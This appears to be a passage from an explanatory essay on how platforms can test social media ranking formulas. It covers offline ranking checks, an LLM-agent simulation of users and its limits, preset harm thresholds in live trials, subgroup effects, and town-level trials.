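A platform can find many mistakes without involving users. It can rank a sample of real candidate posts by the full formula and compare the result with the order each value would produce alone. The table shows this comparison for the five invented posts, measured by Kendall's τ with ties broken by interest.

| Feed | τ with interest alone | With calm alone | With civic voice alone |
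|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Calm scored from 0 to 16 by mistake | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

A τ of 1 means the two orders are identical, so the feed in the second row is ranked as if calm were the only value. A platform might decide that any τ above 0.8 needs an explanation. It should repeat the calculation for political posts alone, since posts about pets and recipes can make a feed look balanced even when its political posts are ranked by hostility alone.

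The platform should also rerun the ranking several times, leaving out a different value each time. If dropping the hostility score brings back mostly protest posts and few insults, the score is faulty.

Some researchers also simulate the readers. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) told copies of GPT-4o-mini to behave like users of X and gave each a name, age, gender and level of education. Each of the 13,835 agents in the analysis went through 20 rounds, and in every round it read 40 real posts and could like, comment, repost or follow.

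| Change to the feed | Average reactions to news per round |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Two news posts added at random places | 0.23 |
| Four news posts added at random places | 0.36 |
| Two news posts shown as if from celebrities | 0.35 |
| Two news posts added near the top | 1.62 |

The researchers compared the results for added posts with those of an experiment on real YouTube users. On YouTube, each extra percentage point of news in people's recommendations raised the share of news in their viewing by 1.36 points. Among the agents, each extra point raised the share of news in their reactions by 1.33 points with two added posts and 1.11 with four. The results are close, although the YouTube experiment measured watching rather than clicking.

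The very large effect of moving news to the top has no such support. Even in the unaltered feeds, 70% of the agents' reactions went to the first three posts. A language model processes the whole feed as one long prompt and may give more weight to the beginning for reasons unrelated to how people scroll. Li and colleagues warn against trusting the size of this effect. Ranking formulas work by moving posts up and down, so the simulation is least reliable for the changes that feed designers most need to test.

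The agents also had no attitudes for the researchers to measure. The Add News results suggest that more reactions to news don't necessarily mean more knowledge, and an agent that ignores a hidden grievance can't show how a lonely or angry person would react to it. Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4o-mini, but they would have to pass the same comparison with human results. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend using simulation only to choose which ideas to test on people.

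### A live trial with limits set in advance

For every value in the formula, the live trial needs at least one measure of what the feed shows and one of what happens to people.

| Value | In the feed | Among users |
|---|---|---|
| Low hostility | Threats and contempt for groups | Warmth towards the other party, support for violence |
| Civic voice | Protest posts, by cause and by group | Awareness of local complaints, meetings attended, petitions signed, votes cast |
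| Accuracy | False claims | Correct answers to factual questions |
| Informativeness | Posts with useful detail | Knowledge of recent events |
| Engagement | Clicks, replies and time | Whether people still use the feed a year later |

Mental health, loneliness and general experience belong in the survey too, whether or not the formula contains a term for them.

Before the trial starts, the platform should state how large a loss it would accept on each outcome. Suppose the limit is 0.05 standard deviations for every outcome. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, well-being could plausibly have fallen by at most 0.040, so the combined feeds would pass on that outcome. Knowledge of the news could plausibly have fallen by as much as 0.114, so they would not pass on that outcome without more data. Neither change was statistically significant, but listing both as "no effect" would hide the fact that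 there was good evidence of safety for well-being and not for news knowledge. The team can also use limits set in advance to decide when to stop a trial that is hurting people.

Averages can hide losses for particular groups. News knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among non-Democrats in the Challenge and rose by a statistically insignificant 0.047 among Democrats. Stray and colleagues looked at several traits and many outcomes, so the result could be a fluke, but it is large enough to test again.

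An average can also hide unequal effects on protest posts. Suppose the new ranking cuts views of one political side's protest posts from 500 to 450 and the other's from 500 to 300. Total views fall by 25%, but one side loses 10% and the other loses 40%. The team should count only posts that meet the definition of civic voice, so that a side with more threats in its posts doesn't appear to be treated unfairly. It should also record who sees the posts, because a town's complaint about its closed hospital can't persuade people elsewhere if only residents see it.

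Epstein and colleagues compared the values in people's posts before and after X ranked them, and their method is a good model for this kind of count. People should label the protest posts, or at least check the labels. If the team labels them with the same classifier that ranks the feed, any protest it fails to recognize will be missing from both the feed and the test.

Comparing four groups of users would answer most of the questions about outrage. One group would get the existing feed, one the new feed, one the new feed without its outrage penalty, and one a feed that moves posts just as far but at random. The random feed would show whether any harm comes from disruption alone. Testing the removal of each of the other values would require its own group, so the platform should use the checks on stored posts to decide which removals are worth testing on people.

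The trial should also run for a long time, because Facebook needed up to two years to see how its quality terms affected use. The Challenge took its last survey while participants still had the altered feeds. Its team says six months is long enough for novelty to wear off, which is plausible. The team also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but nobody has shown this. Surveys after one year and two years would test that claim, and another survey some months after people return to the old feed would show whether any effects remain.

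### When everyone gets the new feed

Even a long trial can miss how a new feed would change what people post if only scattered individuals get that feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, fewer than 7,000 people had an altered feed, and only on their computers, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. They would have a reason if everybody on the platform had that feed. Stray and colleagues expect the benefits to be larger in that case, because public figures would adapt to a feed that rewards constructive posts, and less polarized users would share less polarizing material.

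They may be right, but a trial with existing posts can't detect how writers adapt to what a formula measures, as the political parties did after Facebook's change in 2018. Some writers could learn to express contempt politely or disguise advertising as protest. Others might stop posting about injustice because nobody seems to respond.

A small trial is especially likely to miss a feed's effect on protests, because a protest depends on how many people attend. If the trial feed stops showing the call to march to one resident in a thousand, turnout will be the same and the trial will find no effect, even though the march may not happen if the whole town gets that feed.

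Only a platform can properly test a feed that weighs several values, by giving it to entire towns and keeping the old feed in others. It could then compare turnout at public meetings, how many complaints people write and how hostile those complaints are. Such a trial needs more participants than one that assigns feeds to individuals, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. With 100 users in each of 100 towns, and a correlation of just 0.01 between the answers of people in the same town, the 10,000 users provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

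Members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, which would let people use such feeds every day, including on their phones. Those users will have chosen the feed, so they won't represent everyone. But if enough of them join, authors on Bluesky will have a reason to write for the new ranking, and researchers will be able to see how those authors respond.
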